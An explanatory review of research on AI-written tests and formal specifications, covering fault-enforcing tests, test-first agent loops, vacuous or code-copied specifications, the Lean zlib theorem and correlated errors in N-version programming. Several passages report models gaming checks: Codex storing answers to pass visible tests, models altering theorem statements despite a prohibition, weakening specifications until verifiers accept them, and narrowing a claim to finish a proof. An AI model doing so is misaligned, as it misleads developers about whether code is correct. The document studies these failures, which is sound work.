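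The usual measures of test quality would not have revealed the problem. In both arrangements, the tests ran 95% to 99% of the lines of code on average. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its own work, it wrote nearly twice as many tests as it did from the description alone, but found fewer faults. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others. They still found more faults, which suggests that they were more likely to specify the correct result when they did trigger it.

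Even the better arrangement missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult ones. The models were mostly small and the exercises short. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), another study of Python functions, concluded more cautiously that describing the intended behaviour might help slightly, but that people still have to check the expected results.

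In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote checks from plain-language requirements without seeing any code. The checks agreed with the requirements more closely than with the programs. But the study covered only ten bugs, and the researchers based each requirement on how developers had fixed the bug, so it described exactly the behaviour in question, which requirements in real projects rarely do.

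Often there is no written requirement, so Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had the models reconstruct one. A model read the faulty method and described what its author probably intended. It then wrote tests from that description, with access to the method's name and the rest of the class but not the method's code. The table gives averages across the models for the 318 methods.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a fault-revealing test | Methods with a fault-enforcing test |
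|---|---|---|
| The faulty code | 45 | 62 |
| The faulty code and the description | 52 | 61 |
| The description only | 73 | 48 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |

Giving the models a description helped little while they could still see the code. Models that saw neither the code nor a description exposed bugs in more methods than models that had read the faulty code. The description was useful when the code was hidden, but some tests still enforced the faults. A description or formal specification written from faulty code can repeat the fault.

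### Test-first instructions inside an agent's loop

Konstantinou and colleagues call their separate session "test-driven", but none of their sessions wrote tests and then code. According to *TDD inside the agent loop*, an August 2026 article on martinfowler.com by a Thoughtworks technologist, developers who want test-driven development from an agent usually tell it to write both the tests and the code itself, one test at a time. The technologist ran a small experiment to test whether this improves the result.

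Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote programs for three invented tasks: a checker for medical appointment codes, a four-stage tool that turns raw data into a report, and a loyalty points system. Only some sessions had instructions to write a failing test, make it pass, tidy the code and repeat, but all had to produce tests covering at least 80% of the code. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs and their tests without knowing which instructions Sonnet had received. The author also calculated mutation scores, the share of deliberately broken copies of a program that its tests reject.

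| | Tests written, without instructions | Tests written, test-driven | Mutation score, without instructions | Mutation score, test-driven | Tokens used by test-driven sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment codes | 58 and 61 | 20 and 21 | 90% and 92% | 93% and 94% | 8.5 times as many |
| Report tool | 75 and 107 | 25 to 51 | 84% and 90% | 77% to 90% | 3 times as many |
| Loyalty points | 69 and 74 | 21 and 22 | 87% and 89% | 85% and 86% | 4.9 times as many |

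The test-driven sessions had no clear advantage in mutation scores. Opus ranked a program written without the instructions first in four of the five batches, and a test-driven program last in four. The difference in cost is probably smaller than the difference in token counts, because the counts include text that the model reread cheaply from a cache.

Writing tests first didn't stop the agent from testing its program against itself. One test-driven program added the number of employees to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required the wrong total. Other tests ran the program's own code again to produce the expected answer. Agents also sometimes didn't check that a test failed before writing the code for it, or wrote so much code for one test that the next test passed immediately. According to Opus's comparison of the session records, working test by test may have discouraged the agent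 from planning the whole design. In the other sessions, the agent did this planning before writing any code.

The author calls the sample very small and the results exploratory. The results are weaker than five batches might suggest, because the three batches for the report tool all used the same two programs for comparison. Opus ranked those two inconsistently, preferring one in the first batch and the other in the next two. It found no correctness bugs in one program in the first batch, but in the third it reported that the same program crashed on certain inputs. A mutation score also can't show whether a test expects the right result. For example, the €100 test from the discount example would reject many broken copies of the faulty program.

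The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that test-first instructions alone help much, but it doesn't show that they are harmful. The author has stopped using them and prefers to measure the quality of the finished tests.

### Tests that nobody engages with

The programmer Mark Seemann, who favours test-driven development, made a more general objection on his blog, blog.ploeh.dk, in January 2026. He argued that a test is also code, so a developer needs some reason to trust it, and should therefore see it fail before the feature exists. Running the test at that point checks the prediction that it will fail, as an experiment checks a hypothesis. A failure doesn't prove the test correct, but it makes it more reasonable to believe that the test is checking something.

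A model that writes tests for finished code skips this step. The tests pass immediately, which Seemann considers hardly any evidence, and a reviewer can easily miss an assertion that is always true. He imagines a model that writes machine code, which the developer cannot read. If the model also supplied a test program in machine code, the developer couldn't tell whether the program tested the system or only appeared to. Seemann thinks people who accept generated code without reading it are already in that position, and that their tests are "mere ceremony" without human engagement.

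Seemann would accept several alternatives. A developer can temporarily break the code to check that a generated test fails. An agent can practise test-driven development if a person reviews each test, sees it fail, and confirms that the agent didn't change it while making it pass. Or people can write the tests and leave the code to the model. But if an agent alternates between failing and passing tests too quickly for anyone to follow, he sees no improvement over tests written afterwards. *TDD inside the agent loop* similarly argues that a failing test proves something only if someone checks why it failed.

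But seeing a test fail is weaker protection than this argument implies. In the discount example, the test that wrongly expects €100 fails before anyone has written the function, and it fails again if someone deliberately changes the function to return zero. Both failures show that the test depends on the code, but not that €100 is the wrong price. Mutation testing can automate the second check, but the expected price still has to come from the shop's rule. Human engagement matters most when it includes comparing the expected result with what the shop wanted.

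### What generated tests still catch

A test that nobody has read can still detect change. If the discount rule is correct today, a generated test that records €90 for a €100 order will fail if a later edit changes "≥" to ">". Someone porting a program, as Sumner did with Bun, may want this kind of record. A failing test can also prompt an agent to check whether it has broken an older requirement, although the agent may change the test instead.

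*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found that generated tests can be good at detecting bugs. It compared tests on 29 real Python bugs, focusing on regression testing at the time of a bug fix. Tests from a model that had retrieved relevant context detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while existing human-written tests detected five (17%). The comparison somewhat favours the model, because the human tests were general-purpose and many of these bugs had presumably already got past them. It also provides little evidence about new code, for which no fix exists.

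Generated tests can also find crashes when the intended result is unknown, since hardly anyone wants an ordinary input to crash a program. Of the 2,480 fault-enforcing tests that Charoosaei and colleagues followed, seven were in files that later exposed the fault. Each time, a later change to the project made the faulty code crash while another test in the same file was running it.

### When the requirement changes

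Correct tests can also become wrong when a requirement changes. In an October 2026 episode of his podcast, *Why Passing Tests Can Miss a Changed Requirement*, the software engineer Markus Eisele describes building a shopping-cart feature with IBM's coding agent, Bob. He changed a limit in the design from 30 days to 90, but the code and the tests still used 30, so the tests all passed.

To keep its documents connected, the project gave each requirement an identifier that linked it to the related work. Every link was still intact after the change, but the links recorded only which items belonged together. Checking them didn't reveal that the design now required 90 days while the tests' assertions still required 30.

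Writing the original tests from the requirement, without looking at the code, would not have prevented this, because 30 days was correct at the time. More tests of the old rule wouldn't have helped either. A test of day 60, which falls between the two limits, can distinguish the rules, but only if its expected result comes from the new rule.

Seemann's advice to watch a test fail is more useful here than it was for the discount rule. Once someone updates the tests to 90 days, at least one of them should fail until the code changes too. If the requirement has changed and every test still passes on the old code, the tests probably don't check the new rule.

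## What AI-written specifications rule out

A formal specification can cover every input, but if a model writes it after reading the code, it can copy a mistake just as a generated test can. In the shop example, orders of €100 or more should get 10% off, but the faulty program gives the discount only above €100. The table shows four specifications that a model might write for this program, and which of three programs would satisfy each one.

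| Specification | The faulty program | A correct program | A program that always charges €0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous: no requirement on the price | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Weak: the price is never more than the order total | Satisfies it | Satisfies it | Satisfies it |
| Implementation-led: 10% off orders above €100, full price otherwise | Satisfies it | Fails | Fails |
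| Faithful: 10% off orders of €100 or more, full price otherwise | Fails | Satisfies it | Fails |

The weak specification would at least exclude a program that adds 10% to the bill. The implementation-led specification is strict, because it allows only one price for each order. A reviewer who checked only for strictness would approve it, even though the corrected program would fail it.

### Specifications for programs that may be wrong

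In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (October 2026) measured how often models write each kind of specification. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems; 500 of the programs were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received the problem description and one program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification in ACSL, a notation for stating what a C function must do. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that the program satisfied the specification.

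Most earlier studies assumed that the program was correct, so they could count a successful proof as a success for the specification. If the program is wrong, a successful proof means that the specification is flawed. The program breaks the requirement on at least one input, and a faithful specification would prohibit what it does there, so no valid proof could exist. A specification that allows the proof to succeed either permits the wrong answer or excludes the inputs that produce it. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because the specification may be faithful, it may be wrong in some other way, or the verifier may have run out of time.

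To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues ran each wrong program on up to 40 test inputs, using its specification as a runtime check. They recorded how often the check stopped runs that gave wrong answers and how often it stopped runs that gave right ones. The table combines the results for the three models, which made 2,709 attempts in total.

| What the model wrote for a wrong program | Result of verification | Attempts | Share |
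|---|---|---|---|
| Text that was not valid ACSL | Not run | 979 | 36% |
| A faithful specification | Failed | 676 | 25% |
| A specification that misstated the requirement | Failed | 368 | 14% |
| A specification the researchers could not classify | Failed | 501 | 18% |
| An implementation-led specification ("misled", in the paper's terms) | Passed | 111 | 4% |
| A weak specification | Passed | 74 | 3% |

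Only a quarter of the attempts produced a faithful specification, and the three models differed by less than two percentage points. False passes were much rarer, at 185, or about one in nine of the valid specifications. In 60% of the false passes, the specification repeated the code's error rather than just being too loose to exclude it. GPT-5.5 had the fewest false passes, at 33, but in 27 of them the specification repeated the code's error.

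The labels are approximate. As the paper describes the automatic rule, a passing specification counts as implementation-led if its runtime check stopped a substantial share of the test runs. A specification that copied the faulty code exactly would stop none of them, so the rule should class it as weak. The study's manual check is therefore better evidence of how common each type is relative to the other. People classified 150 specifications and judged 48 to be implementation-led and 27 to be weak, close to the rule's 45 and 30. The unclassified cases, most from GPT-5.5, often used definitions too complex for the runtime check. Some of these may be faithful, and none was a false pass.

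### What a successful proof was worth

A developer normally doesn't know whether a program is correct. How much a successful proof should raise their confidence in it depends on how often correct programs pass and how often wrong ones do, and the study reports both rates.

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Wrong programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 of 500 (25.2%) | 33 of 903 (3.7%) |
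| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 of 500 (15.6%) | 69 of 903 (7.6%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 of 500 (14.6%) | 83 of 903 (9.2%) |

With GPT-5.4-mini, more wrong programs than correct ones passed, partly because the collection contained more wrong programs. If half the programs had been correct, about 61% of those that passed with that model's specifications would have been correct, compared with 87% for GPT-5.5. Passing with a GPT-5.5 specification is therefore reasonable evidence that a program is correct, but far from the certainty people associate with a proof. The proof is valid in every case, but the specification may still allow wrong programs.

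Programs without loops made up about a fifth of the wrong programs but produced 127 of the 185 false passes. Programs with nested loops produced only five, but this isn't reassuring, because the verifier could prove almost nothing about them. It passed just six of the 516 specifications for correct programs with nested loops. If provers improve, more correct programs will pass, and so may more of the implementation-led specifications that now fail because the verifier can't find a proof.

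The study also shows why a model might rely on the code. For the correct programs, Wang and colleagues tried hiding either the requirement or the code. Specifications passed 22.7% of the time when the model saw only the code, 18.5% when it saw both, and 9.3% when it saw only the requirement and the function's name and inputs. In one problem, a shape starts as a single cell and adds every neighbouring cell at each step, and the program must count the cells after n steps. The correct program returned 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification requiring the result to equal that formula, and the verifier proved it at once. When the model also had the problem description, it defined the count step by step, as the description did. This specification was arguably more faithful, but the verifier could not prove that the formula satisfied it.

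If the program had ended in "+ 2" by mistake, a specification copied from it would have passed just as easily. Selecting models or prompts by how many proofs succeed therefore partly favors those that produce specifications copied from the code.

### Repeated repair

When a proof fails, the obvious response is to give the model the verifier's message and let it try again. Wang and colleagues built a version of this loop that tries to keep the specification faithful to the requirement. The model works out what should hold from the requirement alone before it is given the code. After each attempt, a model acting as judge can stop the loop despite a failed proof if it finds that the specification already expresses the requirement.

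Without the repair loop, separating the two stages raised the number of faithful specifications for wrong programs only from 676 to 680. With up to three rounds of repair, the number rose to 799, or 29.5%. Much of the gain probably came from fixing invalid ACSL, since the share of valid specifications rose sharply for all three models. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with the repair loop than with the two stages alone (251 against 256). Its rate of faithful specifications peaked after one repair and then fell. The numbers of weak and implementation-led specifications did not consistently decline.

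When a proof fails for a correct program, either the specification needs fixing or the verifier needs more help. But a proof should fail when the program is wrong and the specification is faithful. A model that can't distinguish these cases may "repair" a faithful specification until it matches the program's fault.

Asking a model for its opinion worked better than asking it for a specification. On 557 of the programs, the researchers tried HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in plain language what is true at each point of a program and then judges whether the program meets the requirement. With GPT-5.5, HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the wrong ones. It rejected far fewer correct programs than the formal method did, but accepted somewhat more of the wrong ones. Its verdict is also a model's judgement and comes without a proof.

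All these results come from models with thinking mode off, so they may understate what the same models can do when they reason before answering. Contest problems are also short and precisely worded. Requirements in ordinary software projects are vaguer, which gives a model more reason to rely on the code.

### Specifications that demand little or nothing

In Wang's study, the models had to express a requirement. Other tools, such as SpecGen for Java programs, generate specifications from code without a requirement and revise them until a verifier accepts them. *Path2Spec* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reran SpecGen and examined the specifications the verifier had accepted. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 25% to 33% of the verified specifications on two benchmarks were vacuous, meaning they had no postcondition or only "ensures true". With the newer DeepSeek-R1, 13% to 19%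 were vacuous.

Any program passes verification against an empty specification. Huang and colleagues think that models facing a difficult program tend to weaken or drop conditions until the verifier reports no errors.

A specification can also look like a constraint but exclude nothing. One program in the study returns −1, the larger of two numbers, or a common divisor of both, depending on its inputs. The generated postcondition required the result to lie between the smallest and largest values of Java's standard integer type, which is true of every value of that type. A search for missing postconditions would not catch this problem, because a postcondition is present.

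The researchers also compared SpecGen's output, again using GPT-3.5-turbo, with human-written specifications. Of 107 verified pairs of preconditions and postconditions, 37 were incomplete, meaning they covered fewer inputs or permitted more outputs than the human version. Another 29 were stricter in one respect and looser in another. The remaining 41 were at least as good as the human version on both counts.

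Path2Spec addresses vacuous specifications by having the model list every route through the program and write a separate condition for each, and the simplest version of the tool produced none. But the tool works from code alone, so it doesn't prevent implementation-led specifications. For the faulty discount program, it would describe one route for orders above €100 and another for the rest, and so record the fault precisely.

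Newer models write vacuous specifications too if the format allows it. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun another team's method for producing verified programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the results, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the verifier had checked matters such as whether they always finish, but not whether they give the right answers. The prompt is probably the main cause, because its worked example has no postcondition either and the model seems to have followed it.

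The same team's system requires each verified component to have at least one postcondition that refers to a definition in a separate specification. This rules out missing postconditions but not weak ones. In the paper's example, a function should return the largest number in a list, but a definition called "MaxCorrect" requires only that the result be zero or more, so a program that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies it. In tests on two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the system's fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of those failures could come from translating the programs out of Dafny rather than from the specifications.

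Sometimes a correct program has a poor specification. On one of the Rust sets, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 (41%) had specifications that passed further checks against the task. For the other 781, the proof added little to the evidence from the tests.

Even specifications labelled "strong" may be loose. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark whose makers had asked a model to write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. Among files with a single function, 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong permitted more than one output for the same input. This is a fault only if the task has a single right answer, as it does for a function that should calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. The function's postcondition requires only that the number not be negative, so a program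 that always returns 0 verifies, even though the right answer for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1 is 462.

People make these mistakes as well. Silva and colleagues disagreed with 20 of the 218 labels that human annotators had given in a second benchmark, and in 19 of those 20 cases the annotators had called a loose specification strong. They also describe IronFleet, a verified system for keeping copies of data consistent across several computers. The experts who built it wrote code that carried out each request exactly once, but their specification did not require this. Other researchers later disabled the code that detects repeated requests, and the program still passed verification.

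### How well models write formal specifications

Two other studies tested specification writing without faulty code, and both report low scores that partly measure something else.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write specifications for the HumanEval exercises in Rocq, a language for writing and checking proofs. The models received a description and a correct program for each exercise. The researchers had a model try to prove that each specification permitted known pairs of inputs and outputs. They then checked whether it also permitted ten wrong outputs, produced by altering the correct program. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed every stage for 46 of the 164 exercises, or 28%. The worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, did so for two.

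Specifications written by experts did hardly better. With the same model doing the proofs, only 50 of the 164 passed the tests with correct outputs, four more than Gemini's. Most of the failures must therefore reflect the difficulty of the proofs.

The study also offers some evidence against the idea that models habitually write weak specifications. Every generated specification that permitted all the correct outputs also excluded all the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues found that the models failed mainly by writing invalid Rocq, not by misunderstanding the task. But the exercises are simple, and nobody required a proof when the model judged that a specification excluded a wrong output. The models also always had a correct program to consult, so copying the code could only help them. The results are compatible with Wang's, because Wang's false passes arose when the code was wrong.

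*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, June 2026) studied a different kind of specification. TLA+ describes a whole system, such as a group of servers that must agree on a value, by its possible starting states and the steps it can take. A model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and looks for violations of the stated properties. Bisharat and colleagues gave 30 models the comments from 26 existing specifications and asked for the formal text. Across 25 openly available models, at best 26.6% of the attempts were valid TLA+, and at best 8.6% passed the model checker. The 8.6% came from prompts that led the model through the specification one part at a time.

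The other three ways of prompting scored zero on model checking, partly because of set-up errors such as missing files, so those scores show little about the models. The researchers tried GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and three other commercial models with only one of those prompts. All 30 models are now old. TLA+ is also rare, with only a few hundred public examples for models to learn from.

Passing the model checker doesn't make a TLA+ specification faithful. The checker only checks whether the described system has the stated properties. A specification of a voting protocol could pass without requiring all servers to agree, and omitting that requirement would make passing easier.

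### The zlib theorem

The most prominent example of AI-written verified software is a version of zlib, a library that compresses data in countless programs. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little guidance. Claude wrote a readable version of the library, ran zlib's existing test suite on it, and then proved theorems about it. A faster version, which Claude would prove equivalent to the first, was still in progress. The main theorem covers any data d smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level:

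decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

Compressing data and then decompressing it is guaranteed to return the original. This matters because a compressor that silently corrupts one file in a million would be disastrous, and no test suite could rule that out. The guarantee took work to establish because the functions involve intricate bit-level coding.

But much simpler functions satisfy the same theorem. For example, "compress" could ignore the level and return its input unchanged, and "decompress" could also return its input unchanged. Decompressing the compressed data would then always return the original, and the proof takes one line. These functions never make a file smaller, and they can't open files that other programs have compressed.

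The theorem leaves these things open because it covers only data produced by this "compress". Most files that a decompressor has to read come from other software. If Claude had misread the format and misnumbered some of its codes in both functions, the errors would cancel out and the theorem would still hold. The evidence that the Lean version reads and writes real zlib data comes from the test suite. De Moura says passing it confirmed "behavioral equivalence", but a finite set of tests can support that conclusion without proving it.

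The theorem and the tests strengthen each other. If the tests give good reason to believe that "decompress" follows the format, the theorem extends some of that confidence to "compress", whose output "decompress" must always be able to read. Nothing suggests that Claude's functions are wrong, and the project includes other proofs about parts of the format. The trivial pair shows how little the main theorem would guarantee if nobody checked anything else.

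A proof of compatibility would need a formal description of the format to compare the code with. Senjak (2018) wrote one in Coq (now Rocq) for Deflate, the compression format that zlib uses. Senjak notes that nobody can verify this description, because there is no more authoritative formal description to check it against, and instead tested it on a standard collection of files. A proof based on it would cover far more than the round trip, but would still depend on tests to show that the description matches what people mean by Deflate.

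*We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes a smaller project with the same division of labour. The author wrote a decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format, and language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of a table that the decoder builds: the table has the right size, each symbol has the right number of rows, every row leads to a valid row, and for each symbol exactly one row leads to any given destination. A table with the same rows in a different order would also have all four properties, but it would decode real files incorrectly. The correct order comes from the published standard, which includes three sample tables that the author checks with ordinary unit tests. ImperialViolet writes that the contents of a proof don't matter "once the statement is correct".

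*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes later tests of the Lean zlib with a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of malformed inputs. In 105 million runs, the fuzzer found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file could specify that its contents were several exabytes in size, and the program would try to reserve that much memory. The fuzzer also found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which every Lean program relies on. Because it looked for crashes and memory errors, its results don't show whether the library follows the format.

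### Whether a proof can be gamed

De Moura claims more for proofs than for tests, saying "A proof cannot be gamed." This is close to true if someone other than the agent chose the theorem, because more computing power or cleverness doesn't help an agent prove something false. Codex's table of stored answers passed 97% of SpecBench's visible compiler tests, but no such table could satisfy a theorem about every C program.

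An agent that also chooses the theorem can't cheat the proof checker, but it can choose a statement that a useless program satisfies, or add a condition that makes the proof easier. The zlib theorem contains a mild example, a one-gigabyte limit that de Moura explains has nothing to do with zlib. Claude, working without guidance, chose a limit that was enough to complete the proof. The limit was visible to everyone and did little harm, and a later version, in a June presentation from Lean (2026), replaced it with a maximum size that the caller selects. But the AI had narrowed the claim to prove it, and someone had to read the theorem to notice.

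De Moura's partial answer is that trying to prove a statement exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof gets stuck. This catches false statements but not true ones that are too weak, since weaker statements are usually easier to prove. De Moura also suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification, and proving that the fast program always gives the same result. The functions that change nothing would fail that test, as long as the slow program is correct.

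### Trivial proofs and misstated theorems

Adding assumptions is the simplest way to make a theorem easy to prove. A theorem has the form "if A, then B", and if A can never be true, the theorem holds whatever B is. For example, a proof that a program correctly sorts every list that is both empty and three elements long would be valid for any program. Assumptions that could be true can also cause problems. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) discusses AI-assisted proofs about Rust programs that depend on "assume" statements and on lemmas (intermediate results) that nobody has proved. The verifier accepts these without proof, so an agent that is stuck on a step can assume it instead of proving it.

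In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that Lean's logical definition of one text-handling function disagreed with its compiled version. If a program asked for a one-byte piece of text at an extremely distant position, the definition returned an empty text, while the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof could use both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement can be proved.

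The fault came from an optional Lean feature that lets a proof rely on the results of running compiled code. The theorem was stated correctly this time, and Lean's proof-checking kernel had no flaw. The Lean team fixed the fault within five days. Lean lists the assumptions behind any proof on request, and the list for this one included an extra assumption about the compiler. The episode is a good reason to inspect that list, which takes seconds, but the list wouldn't reveal a weak theorem.

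Misstated theorems are harder to detect, because every assumption may be legitimate. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) examined a widely used set of competition mathematics problems that people had translated into Lean. Some translations left out part of the problem, added a helpful assumption, or covered only non-negative numbers when the original concerned all real numbers. A model that proves the easier version gets full credit. Models may also make such changes themselves. *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of algebra problems, reports that models altered the formal statement they were supposed to prove, although the prompt prohibited this. Comparing the statement with the original text catches that kind of change, if an original exists.

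A model can also prove a correct theorem without verifying the argument someone wanted checked. In an example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a user gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true statement and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used a different argument. The user could easily have concluded that the original reasoning was sound.

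*AI4SLT* (2026) reports on a project that used AI agents to formalise results in statistics. Three theorems in the project's library turned out to have false statements, though all three had survived several rounds of AI review. One gave an upper bound that holds only for functions that steadily rise or fall. The agents couldn't finish the proofs, as de Moura's argument predicts, but they didn't conclude that the statements were at fault. They kept leaving placeholders where the proofs should be and proposing ever larger structural changes, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before an agent tries to prove it, and that they check the statement again if the proof stays unfinished.

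## Why code and specification from one model share errors

Several rounds of AI review failed to catch the false theorem statements in the AI4SLT library. Extra rounds help very little when the reviewers all tend to miss the same errors. The same problem arises when one model writes both a program and its tests or specification. The less independent the errors in the two are, the weaker the evidence their agreement provides that the program is correct.

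### What a pass is worth

Call the tests or specification the check. Let e be the chance that the code misreads the requirement, and a the chance that the check accepts code that reads it correctly. Let r be the chance that the check accepts code that misreads the requirement, because it contains the same misreading. Then a share er of all programs is wrong but passes, and a share (1 − e)a is right and passes. The chance that a program is wrong, given that it passes, is

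er / (er + (1 − e)a)

Suppose, for illustration, that the code and the check are each based on a misreading of the requirement 10% of the time. If their errors are independent and two misreadings match one time in five, then r, the chance that the check repeats the misreading when the code is wrong, is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. If they share errors, r might be 0.7, with the check correct in the other 30% of cases where the code is wrong. The table shows what would happen to 10,000 programs.

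| | Separate errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Code and check both right (passes) | 8,100 | 8,700 |
| Code right, check wrong (fails) | 900 | 300 |
| Code wrong, check right (fails) | 900 | 300 |
| Both wrong in different ways (fails) | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong in the same way (passes) | 20 | 700 |
| Share of programs that pass | 81.2% | 94% |
| Share of passing programs that are wrong | 0.25% | 7.4% |

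When the code and the specification share errors, a pass is much weaker evidence that a program is correct, even though more programs pass and the team has fewer failures to investigate. Before any check, 10% of the programs were wrong. Among those that pass, 0.25% are wrong if the errors are separate, compared with 7.4% if they are shared. If the check repeated every misreading, all the programs would pass and 10% of them would still be wrong.

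*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (2026) describes a real project that sends payments through a company called Finix. The project tested its code against an emulator, a stand-in for Finix's service, which the same author had written with the same line of models. Payment requests carry an identifier so that sending one twice doesn't move the money twice. The code and the emulator were both written as if Finix answered a repeated request with an error message containing a particular field. When the researchers sent a repeated request to Finix's own test system, the reply had no such field. Tests against the emulator could not have revealed the mistake because the emulator contained it too.

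### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers relied on errors being independent long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Some advocates also proposed running two versions on huge numbers of inputs and assuming the output was right wherever they agreed, so that people wouldn't have to work out the correct outputs themselves.

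In 1984, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986, gives the full results. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students had the same specification and 15 worked examples, and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and checked the outputs against those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

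Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if the failures had been independent. The test statistic was 100.51, and anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed at once.

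About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all appeared in programs from both universities. One common fault arose in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to check is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do, but more than one student handled only one of those cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

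Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" with classroom programmers, too little testing and too small a problem. Their own experiment used six versions and what they considered a more rigorous method. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

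In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't test independence, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. A later NASA-led study ran 20 programs from four universities and, according to the reply, also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, co-authored that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). The critics were right that Knight and Leveson's programs were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, but the critics' own programs were not much bigger.

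In Knight and Leveson's experiment, extra versions reduced failures, but by much less than they would have if the programs had failed independently. On average, one program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. With independent failures, the group would have failed on about one. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have understated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must hardly ever fail.

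### The same problem, given to coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. In five agent systems, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, 23 models were each asked to write the program once in Python, once in Rust and once in Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

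| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | Coding agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million inputs, single program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million inputs, three programs voting | about 40 | 131 |

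The agents' programs were better than the students' on average, but voting improved them much less. It cut the average number of failures by a factor of about 17 for the students' programs but only three for the agents'. Much of the agents' improvement came from outvoting one program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the failures when the agents' programs were run individually.

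Twenty-one of the agents' programs failed on at least one input. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This was true of 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different ones, so changing the system made only a modest difference.

The most common mistake was again geometrical. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. If the points form a long, flat triangle, for example, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, while the circle through all three points may be much larger. Programs with this mistake wrongly report that the points don't fit. Some other failures occurred because the specification was ambiguous about how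 to compare angles.

Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed, which is partly why Ron and colleagues present their results as the strongest evidence yet that N-version programming with agents is useful. But 10,296 of those groups contained at least two programs that never failed individually, so the majority vote would have been correct whatever the third program did. Of the 7,000 groups with at most one such program, 1,548 (22%) never failed.

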